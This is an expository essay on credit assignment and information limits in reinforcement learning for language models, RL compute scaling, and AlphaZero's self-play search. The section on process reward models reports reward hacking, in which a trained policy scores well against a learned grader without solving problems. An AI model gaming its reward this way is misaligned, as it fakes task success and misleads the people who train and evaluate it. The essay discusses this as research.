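Counterfactual methods do obtain new information. The agent returns to the same situation, takes a different action and compares the results. Zhang proves that the average difference is an unbiased measure of the action's effect if everything relevant is restored and the two versions continue under the same rules. Using the same random numbers in both versions can reduce the variance without changing the average. Suppose an action turns a loss into a win in 1% of cases and never does the reverse. With shared random numbers, about 400 pairs of episodes are enough to detect the effect, compared with 20,000 independent episodes for each action. These methods require an environment that the agent can reset exactly, as does Go-Explore's return to saved states.

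### One grade for thirty thousand words

A language model writes in tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word, and every token is an action. The most common way to train such models on verifiable rewards makes almost no attempt to tell these actions apart. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and a checker gives each answer i a reward rᵢ. Every token in that answer then gets the same advantage:

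Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If 4 of 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each token in a correct answer gets +1.73, and each token in a wrong answer gets −0.58. (When every answer in a group fails, they all get 0.)

GRPO rewards an irrelevant step in a correct answer as much as the step that solved the problem, and penalises sound algebra that follows an early mistake. It can still work because it compares many answers. If a routine phrase is equally common in right and wrong answers, its rewards and penalties cancel out over many groups. Like Monte Carlo learning, this method is unbiased but has high variance.

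The Chinese company DeepSeek showed that such crude credit assignment can work well. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it trained a model called R1-Zero with GRPO, using 16 answers per question, each up to 32,768 tokens long and later up to 65,536. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct and in the required format. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The reward didn't identify which of an answer's many thousands of tokens had been useful, so precise credit assignment clearly isn't necessary for success, though it could still make training faster or extend it to longer tasks.

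### Starting again from the middle

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, tested whether assigning credit more accurately would help. PPO already uses a value network to assign credit, so they first checked how accurate these networks were. They took many points in a model's solutions to mathematical problems, sampled 256 continuations from each, and counted how many ended correctly, which gave a nearly exact value for each point. They then took five possible next steps from the same point and tested whether the network gave the highest value to the best one. For most of training, the network did little better than picking at random.

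Undertraining was not the cause, since the networks explained 70% to 90% of the variation in returns. They could probably do this by recognising easy problems, which doesn't help in choosing between two steps in the same problem. The errors also grew later in a solution, where the text differs more from the training data.

VinePPO replaces the value network with direct sampling. A language model can restart from any point when given the text up to that point, so the method samples nine continuations from the start of each step and uses the share that succeed as the value of that point. If 3 of 9 continuations from before a step succeed and 8 of 9 from after it do, every token in that step gets an advantage of 5/9. Each value estimate is unbiased but fairly noisy, with a standard error of up to 0.17. Most steps made little or no difference to the chance of success.

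Kazemnejad and colleagues trained two models, with 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on school-level and competition-level problems. VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy in 2.8 to 9 times fewer updates. The extra sampling made each update take up to five times as long, but training was still 1.5 to 3 times faster overall. VinePPO's final accuracy was also higher than that of PPO or GRPO. This is strong evidence that credit assignment matters, because VinePPO and PPO differed only in how they estimated values. The extra sampling is the main reason for caution about applying VinePPO more widely. A ten-step solution needs about 90 extra continuations, which is manageable when each is a few hundred tokens long but much less so when each is 20,000.

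### Why DeepSeek gave up on grading each step

Another approach is to train a second model, called a process reward model, to grade the steps. It can learn from grades supplied by people or by a program that samples continuations, much as VinePPO does. The trained model then grades a step without more sampling. This lowers the variance, but any mistakes in its grades introduce bias.

*DeepSeekMath* included a version of GRPO with process rewards. A year later, DeepSeek used none for R1's reasoning tasks. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises DeepSeek's reasons. It is hard to define what counts as a step in general reasoning, and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. A learned process reward also "inevitably leads to reward hacking", in which the policy finds ways to score well without solving the problem. Retraining the grader to prevent this takes more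 computing power and complicates training.

*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (November 2026) supports the worry about reward hacking. It reports training a policy with GRPO on grades from a fixed 7-billion-parameter process reward model. The policy almost completely stopped putting its final answers in the required box, and its accuracy fell to 4.3%. Accuracy still fell, to 4.0%, when the training also rewarded correct answers.

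The same grader neither hurt nor helped accuracy when the researchers used its grades as a baseline, subtracting them from the reward for the final answer. Accuracy was within 0.2 percentage points of ordinary GRPO. A baseline that depends only on the text so far doesn't change the average update, so a bad grader can add noise but can't change what the policy is trained to maximise.

If a trainer adds up the grades, a policy can gain by padding its answers with safe steps. Suppose a wrong solution has four steps graded 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and a correct one has two steps graded 0.95 each. The wrong solution has the higher total, 2.8 against 1.9. PURE, a 2025 method that Zhang describes, instead values a solution by its worst step, so the wrong solution gets 0.1 and the correct one gets 0.95.

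Step rewards can also improve the steps without improving the answers much. In *Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning* (2026), a model learned to reach medical conclusions by calling on other models and citing evidence. Adding process rewards raised one measure of how well it followed this process from 0.082 to 0.332, but the accuracy of its conclusions rose only from 0.777 to 0.782. The improved process may still be useful in medicine, where doctors need to check the reasoning, but the small gain in accuracy suggests that a lack of credit for individual steps was not limiting accuracy.

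Some learning methods need step rewards more than GRPO does. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained tiny language models to find paths through a network of 100 points. They proved that a policy gradient with rewards of 0 and 1 amounts to imitating the model's own correct paths. Q-learning, a form of TD learning for Q-values, became biased when the only reward was for a completely valid path. It bases a step's value on the value of the point it leads to, so an illegal jump to a point near the target can get a high value. A penalty for each illegal step removed the bias.

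### When are totals as good as step-by-step feedback?

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, it makes surprisingly little difference whether an agent gets feedback on every step or only on the final result. The agent learns from a fixed collection of n episodes and sees only each episode's return, which is the sum of hidden rewards for its steps. Estimating those rewards is like working out the prices in a shop from receipts that list the items but give only the total. The method searches a set of possible reward functions for the one whose sums best fit the observed returns, then treats that function's values as the step rewards.

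Let H be the number of steps in an episode, |𝓡| the number of reward functions under consideration and δ the accepted chance of failure. For any policy π, the error in the estimate of its expected return is then at most in proportion to

H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|𝓡|/δ) / n)

C measures how well the collection covers what π would do. It is the largest ratio, across all situations and actions, of how often π takes an action in a situation to how often the collection contains that action in that situation.

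Surprisingly, C concerns single steps rather than whole episodes. For example, an episode might have 20 steps with two possible actions at each, where situations differ only in their step number. If coin tosses chose the actions in the collection and π always takes the first action, each of π's choices appears in half of the episodes, so C is 2. Its complete sequence of actions appears only once in about a million episodes, and earlier analyses suggested that the data needed might grow with that number.

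The fitted rewards for single steps can still be wrong. The agent might credit step 5 with too much and step 6 with too little by the same amount, which leaves the total unchanged. Jia and colleagues show that such errors have little effect on the estimate of π's return. When many routes lead through the same situation, any route into it can be followed by any route out. The totals in the collection then fit only if the common routes in all have nearly the same error and the common routes out all offset it. So the errors also cancel along the new combinations of steps that π takes.

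Jia and colleagues conclude that any practical advantage of step-by-step feedback probably comes from weaknesses in current algorithms, not from a lack of information in the results. I think this conclusion is too strong for language models. A language model's situation is the entire text so far, so only one route leads to each situation. They acknowledge that coverage of single steps then becomes coverage of whole answers. If the collection contains a certain proof once in a million attempts, C is a million for a policy that always writes that proof. GRPO also doesn't infer a reward for each step, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to it.

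The theorem covers only data that someone has already collected. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) extended the work to agents that explore. Their algorithm learns from totals alone, and the number of episodes it needs is proportional to H³/ε² multiplied by a measure of how varied the environment is and a measure of how complex the candidate functions are. Here ε is the acceptable shortfall in return. But the agent has to estimate rewards and values together. If it first fits a reward function to its data and then explores as if that function were right, it may never collect the data that would correct it.

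Chen and colleagues also describe a two-step task where learning from the total reward is harder than learning from the reward at each step, whatever the algorithm. The agent knows how the environment works but not the d numbers that determine the rewards. With feedback after each step, known algorithms need a number of episodes roughly proportional to d²/ε². With only the total, every algorithm needs a number that grows exponentially with d.

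Jia and colleagues also proved that maximising the sum of Q-values can give an agent the wrong policy, whereas maximising the sum of advantages can't. A Q-value here is the chance of success after a step, which many process reward models learn to predict. Suppose an agent first chooses between a safe room and a hard room. In the safe room, every action earns a reward of 0.6. In the hard room, the right action earns 1 and the wrong one earns 0. The Q-values come from an old policy that chooses the safe room and would always take the wrong action in the hard one.

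| Choice | Actual return | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe room | 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Hard room, right action | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | −0.6 + 1 = 0.4 |

The Q-values include the safe room's prospects twice, which makes the room look better. The advantages add up to the exact improvement over the old policy, which here is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and this equality holds in general. VinePPO's credits are advantages too, since they measure the change in the chance of success.

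### Borrowing a teacher's judgement

On-policy distillation avoids the problem of inferring credit from results. The student, which is the model in training, writes an answer, and a teacher model reads it and gives its own probability for each token the student chose. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, give the usual credit for a token as

log(teacher's probability / student's probability)

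A token gets +1.1 if the student gave it a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gave it 0.6, and −3.9 if the student gave it 0.5 and the teacher gave it 0.01. Each token can be given its own credit before the result is known.

"On-policy" means that the teacher gives feedback on the student's own attempts. A student that only copies a teacher's solutions never learns what to do after a mistake, because the teacher's solutions don't contain the student's mistakes. In the worst case, a student with a small error rate ε at each step can lose an amount proportional to εT² over T steps, because one mistake leads it into unfamiliar situations where it makes more. Feedback on its own attempts can reduce this loss if the teacher knows how to recover from the student's mistakes.

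The variance is low, but the student learns to agree with the teacher, which doesn't always mean solving the task. Even a capable teacher may give poor guidance after the student makes a mistake that the teacher would never have made. The student also learns from negative credit what to avoid, but not what to do instead. Song and Zheng explain that the update then mostly raises the probability of alternatives the student already considered likely, and does little for an excellent token to which the student gave almost no probability. Most importantly for the search problem, somebody first has to find a teacher that already behaves well.

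A model can sometimes act as its own teacher if it has extra information. In *SRPO* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a model attempts a task, sees whether it succeeded and writes a few short points about what went right or wrong. It then makes a new attempt without seeing those points, and the same model, given the points along with the task, scores each token of that attempt. Without the points, the model gradually learns to behave as if it had read them.

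With a base model of 8 billion parameters, SRPO scored 73.3% on the 2024 AIME and used about 3.8 times less computation than GRPO. It also did better than distillation from a teacher with 72 billion parameters. On longer tasks, it completed 64.7% of simulated shopping trips and 76.8% of household tasks in a text-based world, and fixed 31.2% of a set of real software bugs. These results suggest that models often contain more information about their mistakes than a single reward number provides. Liu and colleagues note that their method does not measure what each step caused. If the model misdiagnoses its failure, the error will affect the training signal for every token.

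### When an attempt takes a hundred turns

Agents that browse websites or repair software face a harder version of the problem. In one set-up Zhang describes, an agent working on software bugs took about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt. A turn is one complete response from the model and the result of its command. Under GRPO, a wrong command on turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of sensible ones after it. Researchers have found that agents trained this way can fall into an "echo trap", in which they repeat safe but useless behaviour.

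Zhang's survey covers 69 papers from January 2024 to July 2026, and more than half of them deal with agents. Many give credit to whole turns instead of tokens. Turn-PPO, for example, treats each response and its result as a single action, and was more stable than ordinary PPO in a simulated shop and a box-pushing puzzle. In TARL, a language model judges each turn, which raised an agent's pass rate by at least 6% on a test of customer-service tasks. The papers used different models, tasks and budgets, so these gains can't be compared.

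VinePPO's method is hard to use for agents. A mathematical text is easy to continue from the middle, but restarting an agent from turn 30 means restoring every file, web page and database it has changed. AgentPRM therefore trains its grader by TD learning, which avoids the reruns but introduces some bias. This grader needed about an eighth as many samples as one trained on Monte Carlo estimates.

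Three methods from March 2026, HCAPO, C3 and CCPO, estimate how a finished attempt would have gone if the agent had acted differently on a given turn. Since rerunning the turn is usually impractical, a language model typically predicts the alternative. Zhang warns that the credit then depends on that model's predictions, and that knowing how an attempt ended doesn't separate a good decision from a lucky one. Credit based on results can also punish useful exploration. An agent that searches a manual for an error message and finds nothing may have made the best available choice, but most current methods don't distinguish this from a mistake.

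A record of past attempts sometimes can't show whether an action helps or harms. Zhang proves this with an abstract case, which the following example makes concrete. Suppose an agent repeats a command only when a server is busy, which is half the time. Every attempt succeeds, and the agent's log doesn't mention the server. If the attempts with a busy server would have failed without the repeat, and the others would have succeeded either way, then repeating the command raises the average chance of success by 50 percentage points. But if the repeat made no difference when the server was busy, and would have made the attempts fail when it was free, then repeating the command lowers the average chance by 50 points. The log is identical in both cases, so no amount of such data can tell them apart. To do that, the agent or its trainer has to put the server back in the same state and try the command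 with and without the repeat.

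## How much can an agent learn from each reward?

Even perfect credit assignment would not help much if each reward carried very little information. In information theory, learning that an event has happened gives an agent log₂(1/q) bits of information, where q is the probability the agent had assigned to it. The result of a fair coin toss gives 1 bit, and an event the agent was sure of gives 0.

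### At most one bit

Suppose an agent attempts a problem and finds out only whether it passed. Its pass rate, the probability that one attempt succeeds, is p. A pass gives it −log₂ p bits, and a failure gives it −log₂(1 − p) bits. Weighting each by how often it happens gives the average information in a pass-or-fail reward:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If somebody shows the agent the right answer instead, it gains −log₂ p bits, where p is now the probability that it would have given that answer. A language model learns this way at every token of pretraining, because it predicts the next token and then sees the actual one.

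At a pass rate of 0.5, learning whether an attempt passed gives 1 bit of information on average, and so does seeing the right answer. At a pass rate of 0.001, a pass gives almost 10 bits, but it happens only once in a thousand attempts, so it adds 0.010 bits to the average. Failures are common, but each gives little information, so they add 0.0014 bits. Pass-or-fail feedback therefore gives about 0.011 bits per attempt, while seeing the right answer gives about 10 bits, nearly 900 times as much.

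| Pass rate | Average bits from a pass or fail | Bits from seeing the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.081 | 6.6 |
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 10 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000021 | 20 |

When there is only one right answer, an agent that sees it can check its own attempt against that answer, so on average it learns at least as much as it would from a pass or fail. The first row seems to favour reward because the middle column averages over passes and failures, while the last column covers only the case where the right answer was the one the agent expected.

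The bottom rows matter because an agent could spend much of its training there. When a language model learns from text, each tenfold rise in its chance of a right answer takes very roughly the same amount of computation. If RL followed this pattern, an agent that started with a pass rate of one in a million would need five tenfold improvements to reach 0.1, and until then each reward would provide less than half a bit of information. In practice, the agent might never start improving, because even at a pass rate of 0.001, 98% of GRPO's groups of 16 attempts contain no success and so change nothing. This is one reason developers begin RL with a pretrained model, which already passes more often.

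The number of bits sets a minimum on how many rewards an agent needs, but it may need far more. The code of the silent lock, with four buttons and 20 presses, contains 40 bits. Someone who could ask any yes-or-no question about the code would need only 40 questions, each ruling out half of the remaining codes. But each attempt at the lock tests only a single code. The first attempt therefore gives an average of about 0.00000000004 bits, and an agent needs hundreds of billions of attempts to find the code.

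### A million tokens for one bit

A language model may have to write a lot of text before it receives a single reward. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compared this with pretraining. Models choose each token from a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 to 100,000, so seeing the next token gives at most about 16 bits of information. A model that already knows how common each token is gains about 11 bits. For most of pretraining, it gains perhaps 3, because it can often guess the next token. As a check, Ord assumed that GPT-4 has about a trillion parameters and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, which would give it room to store about 3 bits per token.

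For RL, Ord started from the length of DeepSeek-R1's answers to AIME problems, which averaged about 12,000 tokens in its first version and 23,000 in a later one. A pass or fail on such an answer gives less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. Long agent tasks give even less. METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI systems can complete, found that OpenAI's model o3 completed half of the tasks that take people about an hour and a half when it could read and write about 16 million tokens per task. Ord guessed that an attempt at such a task involves writing a million tokens, so a pass or fail would give less than 1 bit per million tokens. Pretraining offers about a million times as much information for the same computation.

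Ord presents these as limits on what a model could learn, not measurements of what it does learn. Much of the information in pretraining is of little use, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. A score for partial success can carry more than 1 bit, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it.

Ord's best guess is that RL had nevertheless worked so well because it teaches narrow skills in great depth, while pretraining provides breadth. If so, developers should see fewer unexpected improvements in areas they didn't train for. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found some support for this in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained two models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but the gains didn't reliably spread to other tasks. On many of those tasks, one model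 got better and the other got worse.

### Does RL need 10,000 times more compute?

If rewards carry so little information, further gains might require enormous amounts of computing power, or compute. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, compared two ways of spending it. RL compute goes into training a model once. Inference compute goes into each answer, mostly by letting the model reason for longer. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, it published charts of the model's AIME scores as each kind of compute grew 100-fold:

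| Kind of compute | Score before | Score after a 100-fold increase | Points gained per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 20% | 80% | 30 |
| RL training | 33% | 66% | 16.5 |

Ord treats the slope for RL compute as half the slope for inference compute. Going from 20% to 80% takes two tenfold increases in inference compute, so it would take four tenfold increases in RL compute, or 10,000 times as much. The unrounded slopes give a factor of about 4,300. A later chart of o1 and o3 shows a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase, which implies a factor of about 7,400 for a 60-point rise. Both estimates are several thousand, but a small error in a slope changes the factor a lot.

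As a further check, Ord compared successive models. The model o3, with about ten times as much RL compute as o1, needed about a third as many tokens for the same score, and GPT-5 needed about a third as many as o3. The second comparison fits the rule if GPT-5 had ten times as much RL compute as o3, but it is weak evidence because Ord inferred that increase from the pattern itself.

Early increases in RL compute added little to the cost of training because RL was such a small part of it. Raising RL from 1% of pretraining compute to 10% increases total training compute by less than a tenth. Once RL and pretraining use equal amounts, as xAI suggested they did for Grok 4 in July 2025, another tenfold increase in RL makes the total 5.5 times as large. Ord estimated that a gain like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times more RL compute. Training a model the size of Grok 4 with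 that much RL would use five years of the world's electricity production. He expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability from RL before it became too expensive.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that more inference is often the cheaper way to improve on tasks that a model can already solve. But RL made some tasks possible that earlier models could not do however long they reasoned. For those tasks, no amount of inference compute would have replaced the training.

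Epoch AI also thinks the evidence for the factor of 10,000 is thin, because it comes from a few points on charts without numbers on their horizontal axes. That criticism is fair of Ord's original post, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, but the later paper reproduces a version of the o1 chart with numbers, which confirms the 100-fold range. The more serious objection is that better algorithms change the slope. If an algorithm doubled the slope, the factor would fall from 10,000 to 100. OpenAI had little reason to economise on RL compute for o1 and o3, when it was a small part of the total cost. Epoch AI also estimates, very roughly, that the cost of using models to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

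Three larger studies help to settle how far Ord's figure applies. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of GPU time to compare ways of training models on mathematics problems. They described each run with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the pass rate after compute C, R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Reaching 90% of the possible gain takes nine times C_mid if B is 1, but only three times C_mid if B is 2. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run accurately predicted its pass rate up to 100,000 GPU-hours.

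Different algorithms had different ceilings, and some that looked good early on ended up worse. Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 by using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer. This reduced a mismatch between the software that generated the answers and the software that trained the model on them, which calculated slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. The change added no information to the rewards, so something else must have limited the old version. Poor returns to compute therefore don't by themselves show that rewards carry too little information.

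Returns also depend on the model that RL starts from. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small language models on records of human chess games, then used RL on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it got every move right. Each tenfold increase in RL compute added a roughly constant number of points, and this number was larger for models with more pretraining. For their 20-million-parameter model, the best share of compute to spend on RL rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget increased. They found the same link between pretraining and the returns to RL in a billion-parameter mathematics model.

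Cheng and colleagues tested how far one can extend such curves. They fitted straight lines and S-curves to the first 200 updates of two runs, plotting scores against the logarithm of compute, and then continued training to update 350, nearly twice the compute. Both fitted the first 200 updates almost perfectly. After that, the run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the run that also included coding levelled off, as an S-curve does. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics but much less reliable for coding and planning.

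Ord's evidence shows that, for o1 and o3 on competition mathematics, scores rose much more slowly with RL compute than with inference compute. But how much more slowly depends on the algorithm, the base model and the task, and extending a straight line a million-fold is far riskier than extending it twofold. Models have improved a great deal since Ord wrote, as their scores on ARC-AGI-3 show, although we can't tell from those scores how much of the improvement came from more RL compute and how much from better methods and better base models.

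### Learning from everything else

A learner driver who fails a test gets at most 1 bit from the result, but also remembers the missed mirror check and the cyclist at the junction. Silver and colleagues reply along these lines to the worry that a reward signal is too impoverished. They list three other sources of learning:

- A value function connects features of what the agent observes with later reward, so the agent can learn before an episode ends.
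- A model of the world learns to predict observations, whether or not they come with a reward, and the agent can then use it to plan.
- Other agents show what is possible, and a newcomer can learn from watching them.

For example, suppose an agent has explored a city with 1,024 buildings, one of which contains a prize. It needs only 10 more bits to know where the prize is, and it can then plan a route there from anywhere in the city. Its map of the city contains far more than 10 bits, but the agent learned the map by looking around, not from rewards. Similarly, an agent opening the lock with a display learns most of the code from the display, not the reward.

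Silver and colleagues' reply answers the charge that an RL agent can learn only from its reward, but it doesn't show that agents in use learn much from anything else. GRPO, for example, has no value function and no separate model of the world. When an agent that repairs software reads an error message, the message affects what it writes next, but the training update still depends on the final reward. Methods such as SRPO, where a model writes notes on its own failures, use some of the information that GRPO doesn't. The reply also doesn't help where there is nothing useful to observe, as with the silent lock.

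People seem to learn much more than current AI systems do from the same amount of data. *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) estimates that someone who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour will have met about 200 million words by adulthood. Leading language models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which is at least 50,000 times as much. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Even if the teenager's 16 years of earlier physical experience are counted, the essay estimates that self-driving cars have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data.

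One objection is that evolution has already pretrained people. The essay replies that the human genome, which it puts at 3 gigabytes, is too small to store the parameters of a leading model, which take up terabytes. (At two bits for each of its 3 billion letters, the genome is nearer 0.75 gigabytes, which strengthens the point.) So the genome can't contain what an adult brain knows. But evolution may still have found good learning rules, as the essay suggests, and these could take up very little space.

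Another objection is that words leave out most of what people sense. Counting sights and sounds would raise the total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. But people born blind or deaf miss much of this and are no less intelligent, so the quantity of sensation doesn't seem to explain the difference.

The third objection is that a brain is larger, with about 100 trillion connections, and larger models need less data. Published scaling laws for pretraining treat a model's error as a sum in which one part shrinks as the model grows and another shrinks as it trains on more data. Making the model infinitely large removes only the first part. By the essay's calculation, this would reduce the data needed by a factor of about 10, far less than the gap between models and people.

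This comparison is mostly about pretraining, where models see right answers all the time, so a shortage of reward can't explain most of the difference. The essay does extend the comparison to RL. It says that GRPO makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each problem, while a student might try a textbook problem once or twice. Some published runs make fewer attempts than that. Cheng and colleagues' training amounted to about 34 per problem, which is still many more than a student would make. The essay adds that developers may not mind, because a company trains a model once and can use it in billions of conversations, so a method of learning that would be hopelessly slow for one person can still be profitable.

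### How far a few bits can take a model

Suppose a model is trained to solve problems and observes only whether each attempt passes or fails. If its starting parameters, the problems and all the random numbers used in training are fixed, the trained model depends only on the sequence of rewards. N rewards have 2^N possible sequences, so training can produce at most 2^N different models. In this sense, N pass-or-fail rewards can add at most N bits of information to a model.

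Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* applies this limit to real training runs. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on about 5.3 million attempts. At 1 bit each, that is 5.3 million bits, or about two thirds of a megabyte. If a model has to learn only that much, training shouldn't require adjusting billions of parameters. Thinking Machines tested this using LoRA, which freezes a model's parameters and adds a much smaller set of trainable ones. With about 3 million added parameters, an 8-billion-parameter model learned mathematics by RL as well as it did when all its parameters could change. In supervised learning, where the model imitates written answers, small sets fell behind once they reached their capacity.

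Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further. They started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion parameters, and changed each of its weight matrices W by the formula

W′ = W + v·UΣPVᵀ

U, Σ and V describe the two strongest directions in W, and P is a small, fixed matrix of random numbers. Training changes only the number v. Groups of matrices share one v, so the whole model has 13 trainable numbers, which take up 26 bytes (208 bits) at 16 bits each.

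They trained the model with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 school-level word problems. It went through the set three times, with four attempts at each problem, so it had 90,000 pass-or-fail rewards in total. For comparison, they trained the same model to imitate written solutions:

| Parameters trained | Accuracy after RL | Accuracy after imitation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
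| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Morris and colleagues suggest that imitation needs more capacity than learning from reward because a written solution doesn't show which of its features matter. At Ord's rate of 3 bits per token, a 200-token solution contains about 600 bits, many of which concern wording, such as the choice between "so" and "therefore". A model that imitates the solution has to learn this wording along with the method. A reward contains at most 1 bit, but it tells the model whether the attempt succeeded, and the effects of irrelevant wording cancel out over many attempts.

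This would help explain why RL can improve a language model within tens or hundreds of updates. But a single update can draw on thousands of attempts. Cheng and colleagues used 1.6 million attempts over 200 updates.

The 15-point gain on GSM8K may overstate how much the model learned. In another comparison by Morris and colleagues, the same model scored 88% before training, and training 13 parameters raised this to only 92%. The gains on harder tests are more convincing. Training 13 parameters on difficult problems raised the average score over six mathematics tests from 40% to 50%, while training every parameter raised it to 55%. The comparison with imitation also has a weakness, because the model imitated other people's solutions rather than its own. Morris and colleagues note that using its own solutions might have given different results.

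Thirteen numbers can't contain the rules of arithmetic and English. Morris and colleagues think the model already knew both and only needed to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. Qwen may also have seen similar problems in pretraining. Llama models needed about ten times as many trainable parameters to reach the same performance, and hardly improved with fewer than five.

The bit count therefore limits how much of a model's ability can have come from reward. By Ord's rough figures, GPT-4 could have absorbed 30 trillion bits from its pretraining text, over five million times the most that R1-Zero could have got from its rewards. So few bits could not have taught R1-Zero everything it knew about language and mathematics. But a small change can still be valuable. The robot in the corridor needs only one bit to choose between "always go left" and "always go right", and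 that choice decides whether it reaches its dock every time or falls down the stairs every time.

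## What else did the best-known successes of reward maximisation depend on?

AlphaZero, one of the successes that "Reward is enough" offers as evidence, learned chess by playing 44 million games against itself (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). Each game ended in a win, a draw or a loss, so its result carried at most 1.6 bits of information, and all the results together carried at most 70 million bits, or about 9 megabytes. Yet AlphaZero began with random moves and went on to play 1,000 games against Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, winning 155 and losing 6.

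AlphaZero could do this because it learned from much more than results. Other famous game-playing agents also had help, though of different kinds:

| Agent | Game | Where new strategies came from | Rewards besides the final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Chess, shogi and Go | A search through possible moves | None |
| DQN | 49 Atari games | Random actions | The running score |
| OpenAI Five | Dota 2 | Variation in its own play | Resources, survival and other signs of progress |
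| AlphaStar | StarCraft II | Recordings of human players | Following a human strategy |
| DreamerV3 | Minecraft | Variation in its own play | Twelve milestones |

### How AlphaZero finds better moves

AlphaZero's neural network looks at a position and produces a probability for each move and a value v, which estimates the result. On its own, the network is a mediocre player. Before each move in training, AlphaZero therefore runs 800 simulations, using a method called Monte Carlo tree search. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe the procedure for AlphaGo Zero, the program from which AlphaZero was adapted:

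1. Start at the current position and keep choosing the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. U is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it.
2. On reaching a position that is new to the search, get its value and move probabilities from the network.
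3. Use that value to update Q for every move on the way there.
4. After the last simulation, give each possible move a probability π based on how often the search tried it, and use these probabilities to choose the move to play.

Suppose the network gives a quiet move a probability of 90% and a queen sacrifice 10%, but the sacrifice wins by force. At first the search mostly tries the quiet move, but each visit shrinks that move's bonus, so it soon tries the sacrifice too. If the network rates the positions that follow highly, the sacrifice's Q rises and most of the remaining simulations try it. If the sacrifice gets 600 of the 800 visits, its probability in π is 75%.

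After the game, training adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

where z is the result (1, 0 or −1), p is the network's probability for each move, and the last term keeps the network's parameters θ small. The result appears only in the first term, which trains the value. The move probabilities never receive a reward directly. They learn by imitating the search, so every move has its own target instead of sharing one result with the rest of the game. This eases the credit-assignment problem considerably.

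In AlphaZero, the search creates the alternatives that Roitblat says rewards can't create. Assuming about 80 moves per game, training for chess involved nearly three trillion simulations. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues call the search a "policy improvement operator" because it usually chooses much stronger moves than the network that guides it.

The search also made AlphaGo Zero much stronger during play. The fully trained program had a rating of 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. Its network alone, always playing the move to which it gave the highest probability, had a rating of 3,055. If the scale holds over such a wide gap, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. This comparison leaves out part of the search's contribution, because the network had learned its moves from the search.

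The search depends on predicting what each move leads to. Silver, Hubert and colleagues gave AlphaZero the exact rules, which it used to work out future positions and to recognise and score finished games. The network's input and output also matched the layout of the board and the ways the pieces move. This is little built-in knowledge for a chess program, but a robot in a kitchen has nothing comparable. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, matched AlphaZero's play by searching with a model it had learned, so an agent doesn't always need to be given the rules. But MuZero learned that model from millions of games in which the real rules never changed.

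### An opponent of equal strength

AlphaZero played both sides of every training game with its latest network, so it won about as often as it lost and the results stayed informative. Even at the start, when both sides played randomly, some games ended in checkmate, which gave the network something to learn from. If AlphaZero had started by playing Stockfish, it would have lost every game. The network would have learned to value every position at −1, and the search would have had no basis for choosing one move over another.

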